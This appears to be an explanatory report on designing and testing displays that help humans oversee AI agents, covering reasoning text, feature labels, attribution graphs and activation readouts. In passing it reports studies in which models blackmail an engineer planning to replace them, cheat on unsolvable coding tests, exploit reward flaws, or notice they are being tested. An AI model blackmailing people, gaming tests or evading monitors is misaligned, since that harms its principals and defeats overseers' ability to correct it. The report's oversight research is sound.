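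People were more accurate than the AI on sentences where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of several human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdict for these sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried ten forms of AI help for the human raters. When the display included the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on the AI too much. A display with only search results and quoted passages helped them when the AI was right and did not harm them when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy with this display reached 91.3%, which implies that the raters were right about roughly 85% of the 280 difficult sentences. Showing only evidence probably reduces over-reliance because people have to form their own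 judgement and cannot simply agree with a verdict.

As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the displays that pushed them most strongly towards an answer made them less accurate. A display that helps new overseers may therefore need to change once they know the work, and a team that tests it only in the first week could draw the wrong conclusion about whether it helps.

Other studies also found that AI help is less effective when the AI is wrong, which is when people most need help. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an early comparison of retrieved passages with ChatGPT's explanations, reported that people relied too heavily on the AI. The explanations included ChatGPT's verdict, so the study does not isolate the effect of the arguments alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested two kinds of AI help on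 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. The more effective kind raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

These results support showing an overseer the ticket page instead of a check mark, as long as the evidence comes from somewhere the agent cannot alter, such as a web page or a log that other software keeps. The evidence must also include what the agent passed over. A participant in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues pointed out that an agent's citations direct the reader to the sources the agent followed, although other sources may disagree. The display could list pages that the agent found but did not open, or searches that returned nothing.

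#### Arguments without evidence

Sometimes an overseer has no evidence to check, or lacks the expertise to judge it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, simulated this situation. They gave 125 high-school graduates answers to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and saw one of five displays. The last column shows how well they told wrong answers from right ones:

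| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 0.2 |
| The model's reasoning text | 75% | 54% | 0.6 |
| A summary of the reasoning text | 66% | 51% | 0.4 |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their conclusions that reasoning text persuades people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the reasoning text accepted more right answers than those who saw no explanation, but no more wrong ones, and their d′ was as high as that of people who saw arguments for and against. Only people who saw the one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers than those who saw no explanation, and the difference was just 4 percentage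 points. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements and has a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, so that format is worth testing for oversight. But they still accepted almost half of the wrong answers, which means the format cannot replace checking answers against evidence.

### Reading the model's reasoning text

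Reasoning models write out text before they answer. This text often reads like someone thinking aloud, with phrases such as "Hmm, let me break this down", so readers easily take it for a record of the model's thinking. Palod and colleagues suggest that people trust an answer more when the text before it resembles a human expert's work.

Displays use the word "reasoning" for several kinds of text. Some show the raw text that the model wrote before answering. Others show a summary of that text, and according to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to give their users summaries. A third kind is an explanation requested after the answer, which cannot have influenced it. The raw text of reasoning models can affect what the model does, because each sentence becomes part of the input for the next one, so Passi and Singh's description of all such text as an after-the-fact explanation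 does not fit it. A display should therefore label which kind of text it is showing.

Even when the text affects the answer, readers may not be able to tell how. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured this with school mathematics problems and two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3. The test worked as follows:

1. The researchers chose one sentence in a model's reasoning text as the target.
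2. They removed one of the earlier sentences, kept the rest, and had the model write the target sentence again.
3. If its meaning changed, they counted the removed sentence as an influence on the target.
4. They showed people the text with four earlier sentences marked, only one of which had influenced the target, and asked them to pick it.

The 80 participants, all with university degrees, chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody reached 50%, and people who spent longer on a question did no better. The most popular choice was right on only 40% of the questions. People scored 38% on text from DeepSeek-R1 and 21% on text from Qwen-3, so the results for one model may not apply to another.

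A question about a runner who does several 60-metre sprints shows why the test is so hard. The target sentence gives the length of each sprint, so most readers would probably pick the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres. The correct choice was the sentence that introduced a step-by-step breakdown of the problem. The model didn't need the earlier mention of 60 metres, because the original problem also stated the length.

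This example also shows the limits of the study, which measured which sentence changes the next piece of writing. An overseer usually wants to know something else, such as whether an agent intends to delete a file. The results of Levy and colleagues mean that an overseer should not conclude that an agent did one thing because of another just because the text mentions them in that order. They do not show that an agent's statements about its intentions are worthless.

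#### When the text is useful

Reasoning text is probably most useful as a source of leads. If an agent writes that it will skip a safety check and the log shows that it did, the text is a good clue that the agent skipped it deliberately. If the log doesn't show a skipped check, the statement is still a reason to look more closely. Harmless-looking text is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the agent may not have written down what mattered.

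Palod and colleagues found a hint of the same asymmetry. When people rated the reasoning text as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Confusing text may therefore be more useful as a warning than clear text is as reassurance. But people rated the text after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had rejected the answer.

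Reasoning text is also more informative when a model has to write down intermediate steps to solve a problem. Newer models may be able to solve harder problems without writing out their steps, which would make a display that depends on reasoning text less informative, even if the text remained just as fluent. Placing the actions first, with the reasoning text collapsed beneath them, would encourage overseers to start with the stronger evidence.

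### Long-running and multi-agent work

An agent may run for hours, and an overseer who looks in halfway needs to know what has happened so far. Many tools offer a preview of the plan, a live version that changes as the agent works, and a scrolling log of its calls to other software. Passi and Singh argue that designers often choose these features because the data are easy to display. For example, a scrolling log shows that the agent received a page of search results but does little to help a person notice that the agent retained a false statement from that page.

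A simpler aid comes from the fruit-fly laboratory, where an agent had to work out when each of a walking fly's legs was on the ground. The lead researcher looked at a line chart of the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines move together, an expert can see at a glance that something went wrong at an earlier step.

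In the same example, such a chart can miss an indexing error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one. If the agent moves data between them without allowing for this, every label shifts by one video frame, but the lines still alternate and the chart still looks plausible. Finding this error would require a second check, such as comparing a few labels with the video frames.

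Some tools add an automated reviewer. In AgentGUI, the interface by Zhao and colleagues that draws agents as office workers, a language model called the "manager" breaks a task into criteria and looks for evidence in the agent's record and files. It then marks the task as solved or returns it to the agent with comments. In a test, small models had to produce 15 files from 98 files of invented patient records. After one review, the completion rate rose from 44% to 78% for one model and from 92% to 98% for the largest. But the scoring software checked only whether the files existed, so their contents could have been wrong. Like a green check mark, the word "solved" on such a display could appear next to work that contains errors.

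Tools for teams of agents have to show how the agents work together as well as what each one does. Zhao and colleagues describe several, including Agent Flow, which draws a live session as a branching diagram of tool calls and helper agents, and AGDebugger, which lets a person edit the messages between agents and restart from an earlier point. These features could help an overseer trace and correct a fault, but the overseer has to notice it first. Participants in the AgentGUI user study only looked up facts about single agents, and no study described here measured whether people using a multi-agent dashboard notice that an agent is misbehaving.

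Such a dashboard should highlight the points where one agent passes work to another. Passi and Singh note that a team can fail because one agent doesn't ask for information it needs or passes on incomplete information. Suppose one agent looks up the aquarium's prices and a second calculates the saving. The first guesses $25 for the child's ticket and passes on only the number. The second agent's trace shows a correct calculation from the price it received, so an overseer who reads only that trace will find nothing wrong. To keep the guess visible, the software has to keep the label "estimate, no source" attached to the number all the way to the final answer.

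## Presenting interpretability results

Logs and reasoning text show only what an agent did or wrote. Interpretability tools are meant to fill this gap by showing which inputs affected a model's output, or what its activations represent. Overseers see the results as heat maps, pages about individual features, diagrams, sentences or pictures.

An interpretability tool may describe the model wrongly, or the overseer may draw the wrong conclusion from a correct description. For example, a heat map can correctly show that a model relied on one corner of a head scan, but a radiologist may wrongly assume that the model found bleeding there when it was responding to a label printed on the image. Researchers have tested the tools far more often than they have tested how people use them.

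### Heat maps of influential inputs

A heat map colours the parts of an input that most affected an output. The simplest method calculates how much the model's score for its answer would change if each pixel or word changed slightly. The importance of part i is the size of the derivative ∂s/∂xᵢ, where s is the score and xᵢ is that part of the input. The most important parts get the strongest colour.

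In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. A map that explains the model's decisions should change substantially when this happens. Maps from the simple method did, but maps from some other methods, such as guided backpropagation, barely changed until the randomization reached the lowest layers. These maps still traced the outline of the object, much as an edge-detecting filter would. Viewers could easily find such a map convincing because it highlights the object they would look at themselves.

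In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use tools that chart how much each input contributes to a prediction, and surveyed 197. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38, which created a false peak in the chart. Even though participants worked with models professionally, they often trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

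### Feature pages and their labels

Researchers usually find a model's features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each of the model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is a feature. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in this training makes the entries understandable. A person or a language model has to look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and write a short label for it.

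A feature page shows the feature's label with some of the inputs that activate it. The interface in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also compares the model's errors on texts that activate the feature with its errors on all texts. This comparison can link a feature to a known error, which gives a reviewer something to check that a label alone does not. For example, one page shows a feature that tends to be active when the model mistakes science and technology articles for business news.

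A feature's label may be wrong even if it fits every example shown. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes one such failure in its title. Researchers often check a label by asking people whether it matches the examples that activate the feature most strongly. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, object that this ignores weaker activations and inputs that match the label but leave the feature inactive. They instead measure how well the presence of the labelled concept correlates with the feature's activation across all inputs.

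A label can also describe what triggers a feature but not what the feature does. For instance, a feature that responds to complaints might make the model's answer more apologetic. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers examined 40 features and judged whether each one's trigger and effect were equivalent, shifted or unrelated. They agreed on only 70% of them, so even specialists find the relationship hard to judge.

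Some features may not reappear if researchers train the dictionary again. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the features whose removal has the largest effect often depend on the random starting point of training. A feature page could report whether the feature also appeared in a second training run.

Some evidence suggests that people can use labels to predict activations. In *C²R* (2026), three people each made 450 predictions about when features would be active, based on written explanations. A language model, GPT-5-mini, made the same predictions 97.3% of the time, although the resulting scores for the explanations correlated less closely, at 0.74. This supports using a model to test labels inexpensively, but it does not establish that a label helps anyone notice misbehaviour.

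#### A "deception" label based on 20 examples

Suppose a researcher finds a feature whose 20 strongest examples are almost all deceptive and labels it "deception". The company then runs it on 100,000 passages written by its agents, and reviewers establish what each passage was. The feature's activation runs from 0 to 10, and all the counts are invented:

| Activation | Passages | Deceptive | Fiction | Discussion of lying | Other | Share deceptive |
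|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 5 to 8 | 180 | 60 | 70 | 40 | 10 | 33% |
| 1 to 5 | 1,800 | 36 | 900 | 700 | 164 | 2% |
| Below 1 | 98,000 | 86 | 4,000 | 500 | 93,414 | 0.09% |

The label fits the top row well, but 90% of the 2,000 passages with an activation of at least 1 are in the third row, where only one in 50 is deceptive. If the display prints "deception" whenever the feature is active, the overseer will usually see the word beside a short story or a discussion of fraud prevention.

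A better display would show where the current passage falls in the feature's full activation range. For a passage with an activation of 3, it could print "Activation 3 out of 10. At this level, 36 of 1,800 test passages were deceptive and 900 were fiction." The label could become "lying or make-believe", with a few examples from each activation level. The feature is still useful at this level, because 2% of the test passages were deceptive, ten times the base rate of 0.2%. But an activation of 3 is only a weak reason to look closer and doesn't establish that the passage is deceptive.

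The page should also include some of the deceptive passages on which the feature was almost inactive. There are 86 of these, or 43% of all the deceptive passages, and an overseer who sees none of them could take a low reading as a sign of honesty.

Collecting such counts is expensive, and even small errors by reviewers can distort them when the target is rare. Oikarinen and colleagues found that online workers misjudged about 13% of images, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". Reviewers with that error rate would wrongly mark about 229 of the 1,764 harmless passages in the third row as deceptive, and the display would show 14% instead of 2%. A majority vote of three such reviewers would still give about 6%, if their errors were independent. Oikarinen and colleagues cut the estimated cost of their study of image models from $108,000 to $720 by choosing more informative images and combining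 ratings in a way that allows for how rare the concept is.

A designer can also change how people write labels. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), 12 people labelled patterns in an image model using a grid of images for each pattern. The top row held the most important images for the pattern, and the lower rows held images from around the 8th, 16th, 24th and 32nd percentiles. The study used the grid only to collect labels, so it doesn't show whether people write better labels with the grid than with the top row alone.

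### Graphs of internal steps

An attribution graph shows which features in a model contributed to which others as it produced an answer. Šekrst and Geld describe an example in which researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, a feature for Texas becomes active before the model answers "Austin". The researchers then replaced that feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Because this test, called an intervention, could have refuted the graph, it is much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram alone.

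The features in such a graph belong to a substitute model that researchers train to imitate the original and to be easier to interpret. The substitute may reach the same answers through different steps. The Dallas test reduces this worry because the researchers saw the effect in the original model's output.

A graph can help explain a specific failure. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The graph traced the answer mainly to a result the model had worked out before it used the calculator. Without the graph, an overseer could have concluded that the model had misread the calculator's output.

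A tidy graph, like a flowchart of an agent's plan, can look like a complete account even though the designer has left out many small contributions. One remedy is to draw solid arrows only for links that someone has tested by intervention and dotted arrows for the rest. Making a graph takes a lot of work for each prompt, so graphs suit later review better than live monitoring.

There is little evidence about users. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes an interface that explains analyses of a language model's components to non-specialists, but its user study collected only subjective ratings. People may also be unable to fix a problem they can see inside a model. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compared four methods for correcting a model that failed to recognise urgent medical cases. None worked reliably, although the model's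 internal representations separated urgent cases from the others almost perfectly.

### Activation readouts in words

Two kinds of tool turn activations into sentences. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder describes them without a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one in three steps:

1. A copy of the model under study, the verbaliser, receives one activation and writes a short description of it.
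2. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor to make closer ones.

The score for the match is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

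A perfect match scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

These readouts can suggest explanations that nobody had thought of. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. References to Russian appeared in the readouts well before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

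#### False details in fluent text

Readouts also contain many false details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare readouts from four publicly released autoencoders with the text the monitored model was reading. Between 76% and 93% of the readouts' claims contradicted that text or were unsupported by it. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a readout gave three other names. The comparison covered only the text the model had read so far, so some unsupported claims may still be reasonable descriptions of what it was about to write.

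The same readouts were often right about the subject, even when they got details wrong. A second model that saw only a readout could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Anthropic's researchers read the readouts for themes and repetition.

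An overseer can easily mistake the match score for a measure of truth. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, the score reached about 0.75, yet 78–84% of the claims lacked support. A display that printed "75% match" beside a readout would suggest that most of its claims were supported.

Changing a single claim rarely affects the score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) replaced specific claims in readouts with false alternatives and detected a clear drop in the score for only about 2% of them, although the test probably missed some. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human monitor. The reconstructor chose the true description over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed by just one false claim, it chose the true description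 in only 60% of 35 comparisons, which is not reliably better than guessing. A person would probably do worse, because the reconstructor could compare each description with the real activation.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a test similar to the 2018 scrambling experiments. The researchers started a verbaliser on deliberately implausible descriptions and then trained it in the usual way. Its final match score was almost as good as the normal version's, although nearly all of its statements were still implausible.

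Better training can reduce the errors. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training phase in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made readouts substantially more accurate. Using these rewards throughout training, however, made the text vague and hedged, and vaguer readouts are not necessarily more useful to an overseer.

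Activation oracles have similar faults, and a question can prompt a plausible guess. When one oracle was asked why a model had given a particular answer about electronic locks, it produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the confidence an oracle states in words barely predicts whether its answer is correct. A display should therefore omit phrases such as "I am 90% sure" or replace them with an error rate from tests.

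A readout may also include information from the describing model's own general knowledge rather than from the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found signs of this. For example, if an agent is reading about Paris and the readout mentions the Eiffel Tower, the describing model may have added the tower because the two so often appear together.

#### Do readouts help anyone predict behaviour?

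The most direct test used AI agents as the readers. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour by language models and measured whether specific changes to the prompt made it more or less common. The agents then predicted the effect of each change. Some saw only the transcript, while others could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

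None of the tools improved the predictions. With the transcript alone, the agents ranked a change that mattered above one that didn't about 80% of the time. The full paper, also called *Would this change your answer?* (2026), reports the same result for three families of agents on 1,294 predictions, and one family did significantly worse with two of the tools. Karvonen and colleagues explain that the tools' output usually described the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, both of which the agents could already see, but almost never indicated whether one caused the other.

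Readouts work better for other tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to investigate why a model behaved oddly, after researchers had secretly trained it to exploit flaws in its reward system. Agents with readouts found the cause more often than agents without them, and could do so without access to the training data. Bazzani and Mossing showed that a small model, Qwen3-8B, could guess a writer's native language better from readouts of its own activations than from the writer's essay. But the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better with just the essay, so a team that already has a capable reviewing model may gain less from readouts.

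These results support using readouts to find leads, but not to establish why a model acted. No study described here gave readouts to people and measured whether they caught more errors. Anyone who runs such a test should include a group that sees only the transcript, because an insight that appears in a readout may have been obvious from the transcript alone.

### Images and video made from activations

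Software can generate an image of a feature by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the feature is as active as possible. Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested such images on people in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants studied images for a feature in an image classifier, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with the generated images and 92% with ordinary photographs that strongly activated the feature. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the generated images helped, but the photographs helped more and need no extra software.

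*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses a similar test for newer kinds of images, including rebuilt photographs in which software has amplified or suppressed one feature. It adds the photographs that activate the feature least as counterexamples. A language model makes the choices, but an evaluator could give the same 5,000 pairs of images to people.

The "visual cortex in the loop" proposal goes further by turning a language model's activations into pictures. But an image generator has to invent details, and much of what matters in oversight has no appearance. If an activation represents "the user did not ask for the file to be deleted", the picture would probably show a file in a bin, which a viewer would read as the opposite of what the activation represented.

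A designer trying such pictures could generate several from the same activation and keep only what appears in most of them, as researchers do with recurring claims in readouts. That would remove some of the random details, but not those the generator adds every time.

A video frame that covered a single token would pass too quickly to see, so each frame would have to average many tokens. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging can make a signal easier or harder to detect. Readouts of a secret word were clearest at one point in the text and got worse as the researchers averaged over more tokens. Signs that a model was making up records were spread over a whole passage, and averaging made them easier to detect until the window became longer than the passage. A single video stream could therefore hide a brief warning sign, and a stream that combined hundreds of agents could hide one failing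 agent.

Making the video from written readouts would also be slow, because an autoencoder writes about 500 tokens per activation. Describing every token of a 1,000-token message would take half a million tokens. No experiment described here has tested overseers with pictures or video of a language model's activations, and a few real text examples would be a safer choice for now.

### Mental-state labels

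Words such as "deceptive", "desperate" and "knows" can lead viewers to apply what they know about people to the model. A viewer who sees the label "desperate" on an activation may assume that the model has felt desperate for some time and has a reason for it. The label doesn't show either of these things, and may mean only that the model is processing a sentence about somebody else's desperation.

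Fluent readouts in the first person make this worse. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it, and it also had compromising information about him. A readout included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A separate network, the verbaliser, wrote those words, although they read like a private confession. Their style comes from a stage before the main training, when the researchers taught the verbaliser to imitate summaries by another Claude model. That model had been instructed to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point in the text.

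Public descriptions can strengthen the impression that a readout is the model's own testimony. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* has a section on what Claude "thinks but doesn't say". Šekrst and Geld warn that a regulator who reads such a description could treat a readout as testimony, or treat the lack of suspicious readouts as proof of innocence. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model's ability to describe its own activations better than other models can results from its architecture, and so is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense.

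An ordinary phrase used as a label, such as "knows it is being tested", can imply much more than the results establish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took readouts at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them referred to a test. Flags were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and tended to become rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. So the readouts track something related to testing. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, a model that merely represented the prompt as artificial would produce the same pattern.

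Flagging a transcript when even one of its 50 readouts mentions a test also raises the false-positive rate. If errors are independent and each readout has a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, about 5% of harmless transcripts get flagged. At 1%, about 39% do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their measure is suited to comparisons, not to estimating how strongly the model believes it is being tested. The label "Test-related wording in 1 of 50 readouts" would be more accurate than "knows it is being tested".

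#### The case for keeping the words

Mental-state labels can also predict behaviour. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They then removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text, which left a direction for each emotion, like the "cat direction" described earlier.

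The directions responded to meaning as well as to individual words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the readings changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, although the rest of the sentence stayed the same. Across 64 activities, the "blissful" reading also had a correlation of 0.71 with how strongly the model preferred each activity.

The researchers then steered the model by adding a direction to its activations, or subtracting one, while it worked. They gave it programming tasks that it could not complete honestly and measured how often it cheated on the tests. Cheating rose from about 5% when they subtracted the "desperate" direction to about 70% when they added it. The "calm" direction had the opposite effect.

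One of these results is a good reason for monitoring. In one example, added "desperate" activity led the model to cheat, but its text showed no clear signs of desperation. A suitable reading could therefore warn an overseer about something the reasoning text leaves out. The word "desperate" is also easier to remember than "direction 88", and it correctly suggests an agent under pressure that may cut corners. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* even argues for a kind of "psychiatric monitoring" of language models.

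But everyday psychology gives poor predictions in other cases, so an overseer who relied on the ordinary meaning of emotion words would get some effects wrong. In a test of whether the model would use blackmail, adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Adding a little "angry" made it more common, but adding a lot reduced the rate again, partly because the model revealed the secret to the whole company instead of using it as a threat. Reducing "nervous" led to more blackmail.

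Sofroniew and colleagues also stress that the directions do not imply that the model feels anything. The readings follow whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, which may be the user's or a fictional character's. Steering experiments show that a direction can affect behaviour, but not how often an agent with a naturally high reading misbehaves. A team that wants to use "desperate" as a warning has to measure that rate on its own agents.

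A display can reasonably use a short mental-state word to name a measurement if it also defines the word. For example, "Desperate" could appear above "similarity to stories about desperate characters", followed by the current reading, its usual range and the share of runs with similar readings in which the agent cheated.

### Rules for the display

The evidence suggests the following rules. The last column lists evidence from tests on people, which is much scarcer than evidence about the tools themselves.

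| Rule | Reason | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|
| Show examples from the full range, including counterexamples | Labels based on the strongest examples can fail at ordinary levels | People have labelled patterns from such a grid, but without a comparison with top examples alone |
| Print the tested error rate for the current level | The same label can be right 90% of the time at one level and 2% at another | No |
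| Show the raw activation and its usual range | A label alone hides whether the reading is strong or weak | No |
| Name what was measured | Mental-state words suggest more than the test established | No |
| Prefer real examples to generated pictures | Real examples contain no invented details | Yes, for features of an image classifier |
| Put the source text beside a readout | The overseer can check some of the claims | Only in fact-checking, where passages without a verdict helped |

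Bajwa and Poesio describe another display of internal readings that was tested on people, though for a different purpose. The dashboard, by Chen and colleagues (2024), used probes to show what a chatbot had inferred about its user's age, gender, education and social class. It helped participants expose biased behaviour and gave them a greater sense of control. Unlike overseers, participants could see at once when a reading was wrong, because they knew their own age and education.

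Overseers need to learn from experience how often a "deception" reading is right. A team could regularly insert recorded runs whose outcome it already knows into the display, such as one where an agent hid an error and one where an agent wrote a story about hiding errors.

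## Testing a display before relying on it

A team can use recorded runs with known outcomes to test whether people catch more faults with a new display than without it, as well as to train overseers. Few of the displays described so far have been tested this way with people overseeing AI, so a team that wants to adopt one usually has to run its own test.

### Building the test

The test should copy one decision that overseers make at work. Suppose a company's overseers use a plain log of its agents' runs to decide whether to send a run to an engineer, and the company wants to replace the log with a checklist. The test question is then "Would you send this run to an engineer?" A vaguer question, such as "Does anything look unusual?", has no right answer, because a run can be both unusual and harmless.

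Next, the team collects runs for which it knows the right answer. Past incidents supply some faulty runs, but only ones that somebody noticed, so the team also has to plant faults. Editing a finished record is quick, but people may learn to spot the edits. Rigging the task is more realistic. For example, the team can delete a price from a web page and keep the runs in which the agent invents a price. Someone then confirms each fault from the logs and files without using either display.

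The faults used to test a display should include skipped steps, invented values, forbidden actions and false reports of success. They should also include some kinds of fault that the designers did not have in mind and some faults that the automated monitor misses.

The test set also needs cases that look odd but are harmless, such as an agent that makes 400 tool calls because the job is large, or a short story about a liar that sets off a deception probe. Without them, people could score well by flagging anything strange. A small pilot shows whether the cases are hard enough, since two displays will look equally good if nearly everyone catches every fault.

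The team then assigns people to displays at random, because keen volunteers might otherwise choose the new one. Everyone judges the same runs, in random order, with the same time limit. The test compares four conditions:

- the new display
- the current display
- no display, meaning the raw record without charts, colours or summaries
- the automated monitor alone

Comparing a new display with the raw record matters because the new display could beat a bad old one and still be worse than no display. The team can test the monitor without participants by running it on the same cases, with its threshold set to give the same false-alarm rate as the people. If the monitor catches as many faults as they do, their judgement adds nothing to the monitor's results. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" to mean that people and AI do better together than either does alone, and they treat it as the most demanding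 form of effective oversight.

For each run, the software records the person's decision, how certain they were, how long they took and any outside checks they made, such as opening the full log or searching the web. The team chooses its main measure before seeing the results, because comparing two equally good displays on twelve independent measures would give it a 46% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

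### Liking, ease and speed

People often like displays that do not help them. In one experiment, most viewers preferred colour strips to line charts, even though the line charts showed trends better. Ease of use is also a poor guide to whether a display helps, because leaving out an awkward detail makes a display easier to use.

Faster checking can be less accurate. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) had 141 students look for a rotated T among 23 similar shapes. When only 10% of the screens contained a T, students who took longer to answer "absent" tended to be much more accurate (a correlation of 0.79). A display that halves checking time may therefore do so by making people give up sooner. Comparing times is useful only when two displays lead to similar hit and false-alarm rates.

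### Measuring false confidence

After each decision, and before any feedback, participants answer the question "How likely is it that you are right?" on a scale from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Here are some invented results for the log and the checklist:

| | Log | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 70% | 70% |
| Average certainty when right | 75% | 86% |
| Average certainty when wrong | 58% | 83% |
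| Average certainty overall | 70% | 85% |
| Overall certainty minus accuracy | 0 points | 15 points |
| Certainty when right minus certainty when wrong | 17 points | 3 points |

With the checklist, people are 15 points more certain than their accuracy justifies. The last row is more worrying because it shows that, as with the combined trace display, people's certainty no longer helps identify their errors. Rechecking their least certain judgements would work little better than rechecking at random. If certainty had risen by 15 points for right and wrong judgements alike, rechecking the least certain ones would still be a useful way to find errors.

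The team should also calculate these figures for missed faults alone, because an overseer who feels sure that a faulty run is fine has no reason to look again. But a better display may eliminate the easy errors and leave only the deceptive ones, which people tend to be sure about. Comparing certainty on the same runs across displays helps detect this.

### Rare faults

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In the 2005 experiment that established this effect, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

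Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast X-rays with visible cancers and 50 without cancer to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Cancers still made up only about 1% of cases, up from about 0.3%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an added case. They missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later judged the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought all the X-rays came from current patients.

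Even 1% is high compared with the agent example, where one run in 1,000 is a real problem. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Automated filtering should help, because about 8% of the runs the agent monitor flags are real problems.

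People mostly miss rare targets because they become more reluctant to say "present". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards answering "absent", with no reliable change in sensitivity. Small studies reported the largest shifts, so the average may be somewhat too high. The shift was larger when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right, probably because this kept confirming that targets were rare. A display test should therefore give feedback only as often as the real job does.

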